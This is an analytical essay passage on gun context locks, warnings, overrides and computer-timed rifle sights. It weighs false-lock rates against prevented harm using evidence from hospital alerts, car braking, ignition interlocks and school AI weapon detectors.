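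The second case is a hunter in a wood near a school. A geofence around the school could lock his rifle even if he is facing away from it and shooting at deer. If he stands outside the fence and fires towards the school, the rifle works, even though the bullet may reach the school. A camera that recognises the deer would also allow this shot, since the deer is a lawful target. Knowing the hunter's intentions would not reveal the danger either, because he means no harm.

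This case depends on where the bullet could go. A lock would need the gun's position, the direction of its barrel and a map of protected places, much as Galliott and Scholz propose for military weapons. From 800 metres, a school 100 metres wide takes up about 7 degrees of the horizon, and a compass error of 5 degrees moves the predicted line of fire by 70 metres at that distance. The designer would have to add a safety margin, which would block some safe shots. Still, engineers can measure and reduce these errors, so a machine could handle this case better than the other two.

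In the third case, a police officer faces a person holding a realistic toy gun. Bringsjord told Newswise that the technology could stop an officer from shooting someone who posed no threat. Here, the software would have to detect something the officer had missed. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that no sufficiently robust public model exists for detecting weapons in general in surveillance video. The researchers trained their own, and included pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards to teach it that these are not weapons. A lock with such a detector might save someone who reached for a phone. But a good replica has the shape and colour of a real pistol, so the detector would probably make the same mistake as the officer.

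A designer could require stronger proof that the weapon was real, but often there is no such proof until somebody fires it. The lock would then protect people holding toys, but it would often stop officers from shooting people with real guns. The correct decision when the person is holding a toy is also unclear. The lock should block the shot if it goes by the facts, because the person is harmless, but allow the shot if the standard is what a reasonable officer would believe.

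## When is a lock better than a warning?

Even if everybody agreed on which shots a gun should block, its software would sometimes misjudge a shot. A designer can connect the same software to a lock or to a warning light. The better choice depends on how common prohibited shots are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether users would heed the light.

### How half of all locks can be mistakes

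Suppose people attempt 100,000 shots with guns that have a context lock. Assume that 1% of the shots are prohibited, and that the lock blocks 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. All three percentages are invented, because nobody has measured them for a gun.

| Kind of shot | Attempted | Blocked | Fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Permitted | 99,000 | 990 | 98,010 |
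| All | 100,000 | 1,940 | 98,060 |

The software classifies about 99% of the shots correctly, yet 990 of its 1,940 locks, or 51%, block permitted shots. Permitted shots outnumber prohibited ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly blocking 1% of the permitted shots produces about as many locks as correctly blocking 95% of the prohibited ones.

The lock may still be worth having. Let *D* be the average harm done by a prohibited shot and *F* the average harm done by a false lock. The lock prevents 950*D* of harm and causes 990*F*, so it does more good than harm only if *F*/*D* is below 950/990, or about 0.96. Many false locks would do little harm, because the burglar runs away or the user was shooting at a paper target. But if a false lock were on average as harmful as a prohibited shot, this lock would do slightly more harm than good.

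More generally, let *w* be the share of attempted shots that are prohibited, *c* the share of those that the lock catches, and *e* the share of permitted shots that it blocks. The lock does net good if *F*/*D* is below

*K* = *wc* / [(1 − *w*)*e*].

Halving the false-lock rate in the example would double *K*. Catching every prohibited shot instead of 95% would raise it only from 0.96 to 1.01, so this designer should work on false locks first.

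Regulators face the same problem with a lock for cars. In 2021 the US Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and stops or limits the car. The agency had still not issued the rule when it published *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). One reason is that Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, so the agency estimates that even 99.9% accuracy would produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors. It doesn't show its calculation, and 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million, which is above that range.

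The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If the technology correctly classified 99.9% of drunk drivers and 99.9% of sober ones, about 64% of the drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA knows of no technology that is claimed to come anywhere near that accuracy.

### When the holder has the last word

Suppose the same software gives a warning instead. Let *a* be the share of correct warnings that holders heed, and *b* the share of false warnings that they heed. The warning prevents 950*aD* of harm and causes 990*bF* of harm, if giving up a permitted shot because of a warning is as harmful as losing it to a lock.

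If holders heed correct and mistaken warnings equally often, a warning has the same effect as a lock, only smaller. If they heed 60% of warnings, for example, it does 60% of the lock's net good or net harm. The warning is then never the best option, because a lock is better if the software does net good and having no device is better if it does net harm.

A warning can be the best choice only if *a* is greater than *b*. In that case, it is better than no device when *F*/*D* is below *Ka*/*b*, and better than the lock when *F*/*D* is above *K*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). If holders heed 80% of correct warnings (*a* = 0.8) and 40% of false ones (*b* = 0.4), the warning is the best choice in the example when *F*/*D* is between 0.32 and 1.92. The table gives the net good of each design, measured in prohibited shots prevented.

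| Harm of a false lock, compared with a prohibited shot | No device | Lock | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as bad | 0 | 752 | 681 |
| Equally bad | 0 | −40 | 364 |
| Two and a half times as bad | 0 | −1,525 | −230 |

A panicked holder may well heed correct warnings more often than mistaken ones, because a warning gives her a reason to look again. If the figure in the hall is her brother, she may see his face or hear him speak. If it is a burglar with a crowbar, a second look confirms the danger and she can ignore the warning. She can therefore correct some of the software's errors, which a lock would not let her do.

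A warning helps only if the householder can learn something new by looking again. Holbrook's participants changed more than half of their identifications when a robot disagreed, but the photograph they looked at again no longer showed the symbol they needed. In complete darkness, a householder would be in much the same position. Looking again also takes time, so a warning can delay her even if she ends up ignoring it.

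Determined killers aren't making a mistake that a warning could correct, so they lower *a*, the share of correct warnings that people heed. Suppose they ignore every warning, while everyone else heeds 80% of correct warnings and 40% of false ones. If determined killers account for half of the prohibited shots, *a* falls to 40% and the warning loses its advantage over a lock. If they account for more than half, people acting lawfully heed warnings more often than people acting unlawfully.

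### A range, a home and a patrol

The best design also changes with the place, even if the software is equally good everywhere. The figures below are again invented.

| Setting | Prohibited share of shots | Prohibited shots caught | Permitted shots blocked | Locks that are errors | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting range | 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 91% | 0.10 |
| Home, shots at people | 30% | 80% | 5% | 13% | 6.9 |
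| Police patrol, shots at people | 5% | 80% | 5% | 54% | 0.84 |

On the range, nine locks in ten are mistakes, but a false lock only delays a shooter by a few seconds and annoys them. *F*/*D* is therefore far below 0.10, and the lock does far more good than harm. A warning would be a poor substitute, because shooters who had seen nine false warnings for every correct one would probably stop looking at the light.

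At home, a false lock may get the owner killed, so *F* could be about as large as *D*. On these figures, the lock still does more good than harm because prohibited shots are so common. But the assumed accuracy is optimistic for a dark hall and a stranger whose intentions are unclear. If the lock blocked half of all shots at random, *K* would fall to 0.43, and the lock would do more harm than good if a false lock were as harmful as a prohibited shot.

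The case for a warning is strongest for the patrol officer's gun. A lock would prevent 4,000 prohibited shots but block 4,750 permitted ones, so it would do more harm than good if the two kinds of error are equally harmful. On the same assumption, a warning that officers heeded 60% of the time when it was correct and 30% when it was false would do more good than harm, because it would prevent 2,400 prohibited shots and 1,425 permitted ones. This assumes that most officers who are about to shoot wrongly are mistaken and would rather not shoot, since only a lock could stop an officer who means to commit murder.

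### Nearly stopping a doctor's order

No one has run an experiment that compares a lock with a warning on a gun. The closest medical equivalent is a trial that Brian Strom and colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two safeguards against ordering the two drugs together.

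One group got a "nearly hard stop", in which the computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other group got the hospitals' existing safeguard, an intervention by a pharmacist, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The trial compared a near-lock with a warning from a person, which might carry more weight than a message on a screen.

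The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts in the near-lock group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the other group (13.5%). But International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported that four patients in the near-lock group got a needed drug up to three days late. Although none came to harm, the university's ethics board stopped the trial early.

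If the near-lock group had matched the pharmacists' success rate, it would have changed about 85 fewer orders, so there was one delayed treatment for every 21 extra orders changed. The trial did not measure how many bleeds those changes prevented, so it cannot show whether they justified the delays. Its main measure was whether clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes, so it would also have counted a false lock as a success when a clinician gave up on a necessary drug.

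The ethics board had first rejected the trial because it thought the near-lock was so obviously effective that relying on the pharmacist instead for anyone would be unethical. A legislature considering a compulsory gun lock could easily make the same mistake, because the shots a lock is meant to stop are easier to imagine than the permitted shots it would also stop.

The trial is an imperfect comparison for guns in several ways. The computer had an exact record of which drugs the clinician had ordered and lacked only the reason, whereas a gun's camera may also get the facts wrong. The clinicians all wanted to help their patients, so the trial cannot show how a near-lock affects someone with bad intentions. And the patients escaped harm because hospital staff had days to notice a missing drug.

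Warnings work on cooperative users. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. But even a warning can do harm. In one of those studies, infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

Too many warnings also wear people out. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes how excessive alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with trivial ones. *a* and *b* are therefore not fixed for a given holder, and both may fall as false warnings accumulate.

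### Cars that warn and cars that brake

Cars provide far more data. A forward collision warning alerts the driver to an obstacle ahead, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, combined equipment records for 47 million vehicles with police crash reports from 13 US states. They did the study for PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government.

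Because the researchers did not know how far each car had been driven, they compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often other vehicles hit them from behind, assuming that the equipment affects only the first number. They also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the weather.

| Equipment | Fewer front-to-rear crashes | Fewer such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
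| Warning only | 16% (13–20%) | 19% (13–25%) |
| Warning and automatic braking | 49% (48–50%) | 53% (51–54%) |

Newer automatic brakes work slightly better. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* found that the reduction in rear-end crashes grew from 46% for cars of model years 2015–2017 to 52% for those of 2021–2023. PARTS's later *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* found that the newest cars with automatic braking had nearly 60% fewer rear-end crashes in which someone was hurt.

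These studies provide little evidence about automatic brakes that activate by mistake. If a car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, the method uses that crash to estimate how much the first car was on the road, so false braking would make the system look slightly better than it is. Whether a gun lock is worth having depends on the same kind of error, in which the lock engages when it shouldn't.

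A warning can work about as well as automatic intervention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied heavy trucks from 62 American carriers over more than two billion miles. According to its *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 44% and automatic braking by 41%. The institute had not expected this, and suggested that the cause might be who drives trucks and how they drive, or differences between the systems. If the drivers are the reason, a warning may help a trained police officer more than a householder who has never practised responding to one.

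Al-Ali uses automatic braking as a precedent for guns that lock automatically, but the brake acts when the driver has done nothing, while a lock stops the gun from firing when the holder pulls the trigger. Much of the brake's advantage over a warning presumably comes from reacting faster than the driver. A gun holder who is warned before pulling the trigger only has to not fire, which takes no skill or time.

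A brake also has an easier task than a context lock. Almost nobody wants to hit the car in front, so the system only has to detect an obstacle, not judge whether the collision is justified. Recognising people is harder, even for cars. PARTS found that the pedestrian version of automatic braking reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

### A lock for people who know better

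Most drunk drivers already know that they should not drive, so they would learn little from another warning. With an alcohol ignition interlock, the driver blows into a tube, and the car will not start if their breath contains too much alcohol. Courts and licensing authorities use these devices mainly for convicted drink-drivers.

Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* reviewed one randomised trial and ten other controlled trials. In the randomised trial, offenders with an interlock reoffended at a 64% lower rate than those given the usual punishment (plausible range 37% to 79%) while the device was in the car. The review found no evidence that the benefit lasted after the device was removed.

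*Effectiveness of ignition interlocks for preventing alcohol-impaired driving and alcohol-related crashes* (2011) added four newer studies and reached the same conclusion. Safety+Health's *Ignition interlocks reduce alcohol-impaired driving* reported a median fall in re-arrests of 67% compared with drivers who had lost their licences. After the interlocks were removed, re-arrests returned to about the same level as in the comparison groups.

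Two later studies, however, found benefits that lasted after the interlock programme ended. One assigned 944 repeat offenders to an interlock programme and 983 to monitoring without an interlock, and the interlock group reoffended less in the two years after the programme. The other, described in the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*, took place in Nova Scotia. Some of its drivers had volunteered for the device, and volunteers may have been more willing to change.

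Much of the other evidence has a similar weakness. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a review of reviews, rated interlocks only as "possibly beneficial" because the 2011 review had not adequately accounted for flaws in its studies. The randomised trial is better evidence that the lock itself made a difference.

Whole states also seem to benefit from interlocks. *Motor Vehicle Safety* summarises research linking laws that require an interlock after every drink-driving conviction to 15% fewer deaths from drunk driving. States that pass such laws may also do other things to discourage drunk driving, so interlocks may not explain the whole difference.

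The lesson for guns is that a lock can restrain people who would ignore advice, even if it doesn't change what they want to do, but only while they have to use the locked machine. According to the 2011 review, few offenders take part in interlock programs, which limits how much interlocks can reduce crashes. Gun locks would be limited in the same way as long as people could get guns without them.

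An interlock also has advantages over a context lock. It measures a chemical and compares the result with a legal limit, so it doesn't have to infer the driver's intentions. Drivers also have more time. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* explains that if a driver has to repeat the test on the road, the device allows time to find a safe place to stop. A sober driver who is wrongly refused can usually wait and blow again, but someone whose gun wrongly locks while they are facing an armed attacker can't wait.

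### What happens when schools look for guns

Hundreds of American school buildings are thought to use AI to look for weapons. These systems alert people instead of locking a gun, but they show how visual recognition performs outside a laboratory.

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. Omnilert's gun-detection software was running on the school's cameras but did not detect the pistol. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* quotes the company's explanation that he had not shown the gun in view of a camera running the software.

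The image-recognition software may have made no error, because it never received a picture of the gun. A laboratory test that uses clear photographs will miss this kind of failure. A camera on a gun points where the barrel points, but a wall, a coat or darkness could still hide what the software needs to detect. The catch rate *c* therefore has to include every case in which the camera captures nothing useful.

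False alarms have been more common. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, a ZeroEyes system mistook a clarinet for a gun, and the school went into lockdown. ZeroEyes employs people to check each detection before it alerts anyone, but Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, points out that this check apparently failed too and that the company has published little about its accuracy. In Pennsylvania, Hempfield Area High School switched off a different detector after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

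In Baltimore, 27 city high schools use entrance scanners made by Evolv to screen 14,000 entries each morning. About 30% of entries, or some 4,200 a day, trigger an alert, and nearly all of these alerts are caused by laptops, cans and drink containers. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reported that the scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

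A school official told the city council that the scanners seemed to be deterring students from bringing weapons. The scanners may have found nothing for that reason, but also because few students had ever brought weapons or because the scanners missed them. In Utica, New York, police said a student carried a hunting knife through Evolv scanners in 2022 and later stabbed a classmate. The US Federal Trade Commission cited that case when it accused Evolv of deceptive advertising, and a 2024 settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims.

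Schools can tolerate thousands of false alerts because each one leads only to a brief look inside a bag. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a lock. But even an alert can be dangerous when it reaches armed people. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes how this happened in October 2025 to four teenagers waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County.

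School staff looked at the footage, recognised a bag of crisps and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police still came, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. The students allege in a lawsuit that at least six patrol cars arrived, some officers had drawn their guns, and officers handcuffed and searched them.

Suppose those officers had carried guns that lock when aimed at an unarmed person. If the guns' software had also mistaken the crisps for a pistol, the guns would have stayed unlocked just when the false alarm had put the students in danger. Two systems trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake.

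There is little or no field evidence that AI weapon detection has prevented a school shooting, according to a 2024 paper on firearm detection cited by Undark. Beidi Dong, a criminologist and co-author of the paper, told Undark that the algorithms work well scientifically, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but neither *c* nor *e* can be calculated from that figure without the number of guns it missed and the number of harmless objects it reported.

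### Who should be able to override a lock?

An override lets somebody release a gun that the software has locked. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes soft stops from hard stops in hospital prescribing software. The user can dismiss a soft stop with a click, while a hard stop may let the order continue only after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. A gun designer can choose between the same two kinds of stop.

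An override makes a lock more like a warning. A lock without an override has *a* = *b* = 1, because it stops every shot that the software rejects. If holders override 20% of correct locks and 60% of false ones in time to fire, *a* falls to 0.8 and *b* to 0.4, the same values as in the earlier example of a warning. The value of an override therefore depends on whether people use it more often when the lock is wrong.

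The quickest override for a lock is a button under the holder's thumb. A woman facing a real attacker could press it in perhaps half a second, if she had practised and realised why the gun had not fired. But someone intending murder could press it just as fast, so this lock would stop mistakes and some impulsive shots but no planned ones. An owner used to the gun locking by mistake might press the button out of habit whenever she pulled the trigger, and then the lock would not stop her even when it was correct.

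Making the button slower helps less than it seems. Hospitals can use an inconvenient procedure because a prescription can usually wait a few minutes, but most people under attack can't wait ten seconds. The delay would hardly matter to a killer who has planned for weeks, so it would mainly restrain people in a sudden rage. Al-Ali's case for adding friction rests on such people, since he argues that most crimes come from impulse, opportunity or convenience. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many people it would restrain for each person who needs to fire at once.

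The designer could let someone else override the lock, such as a police supervisor watching through the gun's camera. That person wouldn't share the holder's criminal intent, so correct locks would mostly stay in place. But false locks would also stay in place if the supervisor responded too late. ZeroEyes's whole process, including the human check, is said to take less than five seconds, while Kogler's soldiers fired about three seconds after a threat appeared. The clarinet case also shows that a person who sees only the camera's picture can repeat the software's mistake.

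Whoever has the override must be able to reach the part of the system that acts. At Kenwood, the cancellation did not keep the police away. According to the Bureau of AI, an inspector general later found that the school had failed in how it delegated authority and that the principal had apparently had no training on the system. A supervisor's override on a gun would need a working radio link and a clear rule about who may use it, and everyone involved would need to practice.

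Another option is to let the holder override the lock immediately but record each override. Ignition interlocks already log every test, warning and failure for later review. A police officer who expects an investigation would have strong reason not to override the lock carelessly, and could still fire in an emergency. The record would do very little to deter someone like the Antioch attacker, who did not plan to survive.

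## What changes when the computer picks the moment of the shot?

A lock allows or blocks a shot, while a timed release can also delay it until the computer predicts a hit. The holder still decides whether and whom to shoot, but doesn't know exactly when the gun will fire.

### Mark, hold and wait

In the 1990s, US Army researchers built an early system that timed a rifle's shot by computer, because a sniper's breathing, flinching and trigger pull all move the muzzle. *The Inertial Reticle Technology (IRT) Applied to a Remington 700 Sniper Rifle* (Brosseau, Kregel and colleagues, 2000) describes the system. The shooter placed an electronic crosshair over the target, held down a switch on the trigger and moved the rifle, and the computer fired when the rifle's aim point met the crosshair.

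After about three seconds, sensor errors made the crosshair drift off the target, and the shooter had to place it again. The computer compared the aim with the crosshair, not with the target, so a shooter who did not notice the drift could presumably have hit something else.

The Texas company TrackingPoint began selling "precision-guided" hunting rifles in 2013. According to RECOIL's *Better Shooting Through Technology*, the shooter presses a button once to measure the range and again to "tag" the exact point to hit. The shooter then holds the trigger back and moves the crosshairs onto the tag, which can follow a target moving at up to 15 mph. The rifle uses a camera image to keep the tag on the target.

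The seller, Talon Precision Optics, stresses that the hunter must still find and identify the animal, choose where to hit it and tag it accurately. Its *About TrackingPoint* describes a version in which half a squeeze of the trigger tags the target and a full squeeze arms the gun. Using the trigger for both steps saves time, but a nervous hunter who squeezes too hard could tag the target and approve the shot at the same time.

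People who tried the Army prototype disliked having an electromagnet pull the trigger for them, according to *Army researchers inspire commercial rifle fire control systems* (Conant, 2014). TrackingPoint instead made the trigger harder to pull while the aim is off. RECOIL, however, describes an electromagnet in TrackingPoint's rifle that releases the firing mechanism. The computer picks the moment in both designs, but with variable resistance the shooter's own finger completes the pull.

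Smart Shooter's SMASH is a sight for ordinary assault rifles. *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (Cox, 2020) describes a demonstration by a company representative. The representative put the crosshairs on the target and held down a button on the handguard. When he released the button, the sight locked onto the target and showed him where to aim. He then held the trigger and moved the crosshairs toward that point, and the rifle would fire when they reached it.

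SMASH fires only if the shooter is still holding down the trigger at the moment the computer picks, American Security Today reports, so letting go cancels the shot. Pointing the rifle elsewhere also prevents it. TrackingPoint's rifles presumably work the same way, since the shooter has to keep the trigger back until the marks meet. A SMASH user can also fire at once without locking onto a target, which soldiers may need to do at close quarters.

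### Does it hit more often?

In an unusually well-documented set of tests by Brosseau and colleagues, a test engineer fired ten rounds at 800 metres with the timed-release rifle, and an Army sniper fired ten at the same distance with a standard rifle and telescopic sight. All of the engineer's rounds hit a man-sized target, but not all of the sniper's did.

But the two groups of shots were about equally scattered, with a standard deviation of roughly 16 cm in each direction. The sniper missed because his shots landed on average 36 cm too far to the right, and the target was only 50 cm wide. Wind instruments along the range fed their readings to the engineer's computer, while the sniper had to estimate the wind without the partner who normally helps, and could not see where his rounds landed until he had finished. The test therefore shows the value of measuring the wind, but provides little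 evidence on whether it helps to let a computer time the shot.

In an earlier test, the engineer and a sniper shot almost equally tight groups with the timed-release rifle. This is consistent with the computer compensating for a lack of skill, but neither shooter fired an ordinary rifle for comparison.

TrackingPoint made the same point about skill in its publicity. The Gipster (2013), a blog that reposted a range test by the technology site Ars Technica, describes a first-time rifle shooter using one of the company's $17,000 rifles. It also describes a hit in the middle of a target at 1,008 yards (922 metres). RECOIL complained that no press report had yet compared the system with an ordinary rifle.

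The best-known figures for SMASH come from its maker and its users. We Are The Mighty reports that the company claims a 95% hit rate, and that the Israeli military, which used thousands of the sights in Gaza, said they quadrupled soldiers' chances of hitting a target. A chance can quadruple only if it started at 25% or lower, so the claim must refer to difficult shots. Without knowing the distances, the targets and the number of rounds, nobody can tell whether the chances rose from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%.

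In Forces News' *New intelligent sighting system lets British forces SMASH aerial drones*, an officer of the Royal Air Force Regiment says a trained user of the new sight has up to an 80% chance of hitting a drone with the first round, compared with zero for a conventional sight. He presumably means that first-round hits with a conventional sight are very rare. Since he says "up to", 80% is the best result, not the average.

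All of these figures could also mislead because a timed release withholds shots that are likely to miss. Suppose soldiers with ordinary sights get 100 chances to shoot, fire every time and hit 20 targets. With a timed release, the sight withholds 75 of those shots, and 20 of the other 25 hit. The hit rate per round rises from 20% to 80%, but the soldiers hit no more targets. They do use less ammunition and send fewer stray bullets past the targets, which matters a great deal in a town. But a soldier facing an armed drone needs to know the chance of hitting it before it arrives, which the hit rate per round doesn't show.

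The US Army ran a more suitable comparison in September 2020. According to Shephard Media's *US Army puts SMASH 2000 to the test*, soldiers at Aberdeen Proving Ground fired thousands of rounds, some with SMASH and some with standard Army sights, at fixed, moving and pop-up targets 25 to 400 metres away. *Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army* (Ball, 2020) gives no hit rates from the trial. It quotes the project officer, who thought SMASH could make soldiers significantly more lethal but still had to collect the data. The Army has since bought the sights, which suggests it was satisfied but doesn't show how large the benefit was.

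A four-year programme for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory included simulator work on "coincident firing", which delays a shot until the weapon is on target. Cohort's *Assisted engagement for soldiers could be a game changer* (2017) reports that this and other aids could significantly improve soldiers' performance. Cohort owns the contractor that led the research, but the contractor's own specialist said many questions would remain open until someone tested the ideas in more realistic conditions.

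### Rifles against drones

SMASH entered Israeli service in 2018, and US special operations forces were using it in Syria by 2020, according to TWZ's *British Army Paratroopers Get Computerized Rifle Sights To Shoot Down Drones*. Britain first ordered 225 sights for £4.6 million, according to the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers*. Forces News later put the number in use at around 500. Janes reported that the first unit to receive them, an airborne brigade, was issuing one to each platoon. The brigade said its medics and signallers, who shoot less often than infantry, were now more accurate than ever.

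American orders grew quickly in 2026. In March, a Pentagon task force ordered just over 200 sights for $6.1 million, or about $30,000 each if the price covered nothing else. The Army placed a $10.7 million order in May, according to *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (Schogol, 2026). In June, the Marine Corps placed a $3.4 million follow-on order, the company announced in *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE* (sUAS News, 2026).

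The largest contract came at the end of September, when the Pentagon's counter-drone task force agreed to buy up to $150 million worth of SMASH equipment. *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026) describes that sum as a ceiling, so actual orders may be much smaller.

Armies use the sights as a last layer of defence against drones. Larger weapons engage drones farther away, and soldiers with rifles shoot at the small ones that get through. A timed release suits this job because a small drone is hard to hit and has nobody on board who might surrender. Its success against drones is therefore weak evidence that soldiers should use it against people, although the same sight also works on ground targets.

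A soldier using the sight still has to choose the drone, lock onto it, hold the trigger and bring the rifle into line. Fox News therefore overstated what the sight does when it covered a live-fire exercise in Germany in June 2025 under a headline about scopes that "automatically shoot down" drones.

In the remotely operated version, the operator no longer holds the gun, and motors move the barrel. RTVI's *Прицел с интеллектом*, a Russian-language report, describes this version, the SMASH Hopper 5000, as a light weapon station on a tripod or vehicle that an operator controls from a safe distance. This is still a timed release as long as the operator chooses the target and approves the shot. A station that also chose its own targets would raise the problems of autonomous firing.

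### The gap between consent and shot

Someone who has doubts about firing an ordinary rifle can choose not to pull the trigger. With a timed release, once the holder has pulled the trigger, continuing to hold it counts as consent, and the holder has to let go or move the barrel away to withdraw that consent. In the short time before the shot, the holder is in a similar position to the supervisor of an autonomous gun, who has to act to prevent it from firing.

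The gap between the trigger pull and the shot may last only a fraction of a second for a steady shooter at close range. In the Ars Technica test at 1,008 yards, it lasted several seconds. The bullet then took more than a second to arrive, as it would from any rifle.

Suppose the gap lasts three seconds, and the holder needs half a second to notice a change and let go. If the target raises his hands during the first two and a half seconds, the holder can still cancel the shot, but in the last half-second it is too late. A bystander walking at normal speed can cover about 70 cm in that half-second, more than the width of the Army's target. An ordinary rifle has a similar half-second, because a shooter who has begun to pull the trigger can't easily stop. The timed release leaves that half-second the same length but adds the two and a half seconds before it, when the gun will fire unless the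 holder lets go.

The holder may also be slow to notice a change, since lining up two marks on a magnified display takes attention. A reviewer for The Truth About Guns wrote that TrackingPoint's rifle "fires itself" and that the moment comes as a surprise. Instructors teach users of ordinary rifles to squeeze slowly so that the shot surprises them in much the same way, because people who know exactly when a gun will fire tend to flinch. The difference is partly one of degree, but a shooter squeezing an ordinary trigger can slow down if something looks wrong. Hit rates on paper targets don't measure how often people would let go in time.

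Letting the computer pick the moment of the shot can also protect bystanders. Smart Shooter promotes SMASH for hostage situations, in which the target may be exposed only briefly. By the time a person sees the hostage move aside and fires, the opening may have closed, whereas a computer can react almost immediately. This helps the hostage only if the computer keeps track of which person is which, and the company's page gives no test results.

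The published descriptions of these sights mention checks on aim but none on the target's identity. A company executive told Schogol that the user identifies the target and locks on, and SMASH then tracks it and times the shot. TrackingPoint's software follows a patch of the image, and a man who drops his weapon and raises his hands may still match that patch. Forces News reports that SMASH can draw a box around a drone in response to its spinning rotors or swaying flight, so it would presumably do the same for a friendly drone.

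SMASH does seem to check for some obstacles. According to Defense Update, it shows a "no fire" indication when the shot is likely to miss or to hit something other than the intended target. That might save a bystander who steps in front of the target, but the check only predicts where the bullet will go and doesn't assess whether the target has become someone the soldier must not shoot.

A time limit would reduce the risk. A US directive requires autonomous weapons to finish an attack within the time their operators intended, or else stop or seek new input, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). The same rule would suit a rifle sight well, though a sight isn't an autonomous weapon. For example, the sight could cancel the shooter's approval after two seconds and require another trigger pull. The shooter would lose some long-range shots, because lining up can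 take longer than that.

A shooter who has to hold the trigger can also call off the shot by letting go, which isn't always possible with some newer weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes drones with "last mile" autonomy, which complete an attack on their own if jamming cuts the link to the operator. A person made the main choices beforehand but can no longer call off the attack. A remotely operated gun with a timed release could create the same problem if it kept firing after losing contact. Its designer could prevent this by making the gun treat a lost signal as a released trigger.

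### The same block for poor aim and forbidden targets

The trigger block that holds back a badly aimed shot in a timed release could also hold back a shot at a forbidden target. In the rule "fires if H and A", a designer would change A from "the round is likely to hit" to "the round is likely to hit and the target is permitted", without changing the trigger block. Al-Ali's proposal for limited-target firearms in Verfassungsblog uses the same idea.

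The SMASH X4 may already work a little like a context lock, though unintentionally. Forces News reports that when the sight is used against drones, it unlocks the trigger only after it has found something that moves like a drone. In that mode, a soldier who aimed at a person standing still would presumably be unable to fire. The trigger lock is meant to avoid wasting ammunition.

Recognising forbidden targets more generally is much harder. In the US Army presentation *Opportunistic Sensing of Human Autonomy Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, Tweedell (2022) calls current AI for small arms "brittle and narrowly-defined". Target recognition can fail in situations its training didn't cover, or when an enemy changes appearance.

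An aiming aid and a lock also need different rules about when the holder can fire without the computer. A SMASH user can bypass the computer by pressing a button, and RTVI reports that the X4 has an engraved aiming mark for shooting without battery power. Both features make sense in an aiming aid, but they would defeat a lock meant to stop murder.

The software would also have to delay some shots and cancel others. If a child runs between the soldier and an attacker, the gun can wait until the child has passed and then fire. If the attacker surrenders, the software would have to cancel the soldier's approval, so that the gun could fire only after a new trigger pull. Otherwise, if the soldier's finger was still on the trigger, the gun could fire as soon as the camera lost sight of the raised hands.

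## What happens when no human pulls the trigger?

A timed release begins with a trigger pull by somebody holding the gun. A robotic turret has no holder in that sense, only an operator at a screen, and makers and reporters call almost any such turret "autonomous". The word covers three arrangements:

- In remote firing, the operator finds the target on a camera, aims and presses a fire button. The gun fires if H.
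- In approved firing, software finds and tracks a target, and the operator presses a button to approve the attack. The gun fires if H and A.
- In supervised firing, software picks the target and fires unless the operator stops it. The gun fires if A and not S.

A weapon fires autonomously when its human supervisor can only intervene, but not when a human must approve the shot. Military writers describe the supervisor as "on the loop" and the person who must approve as "in the loop".

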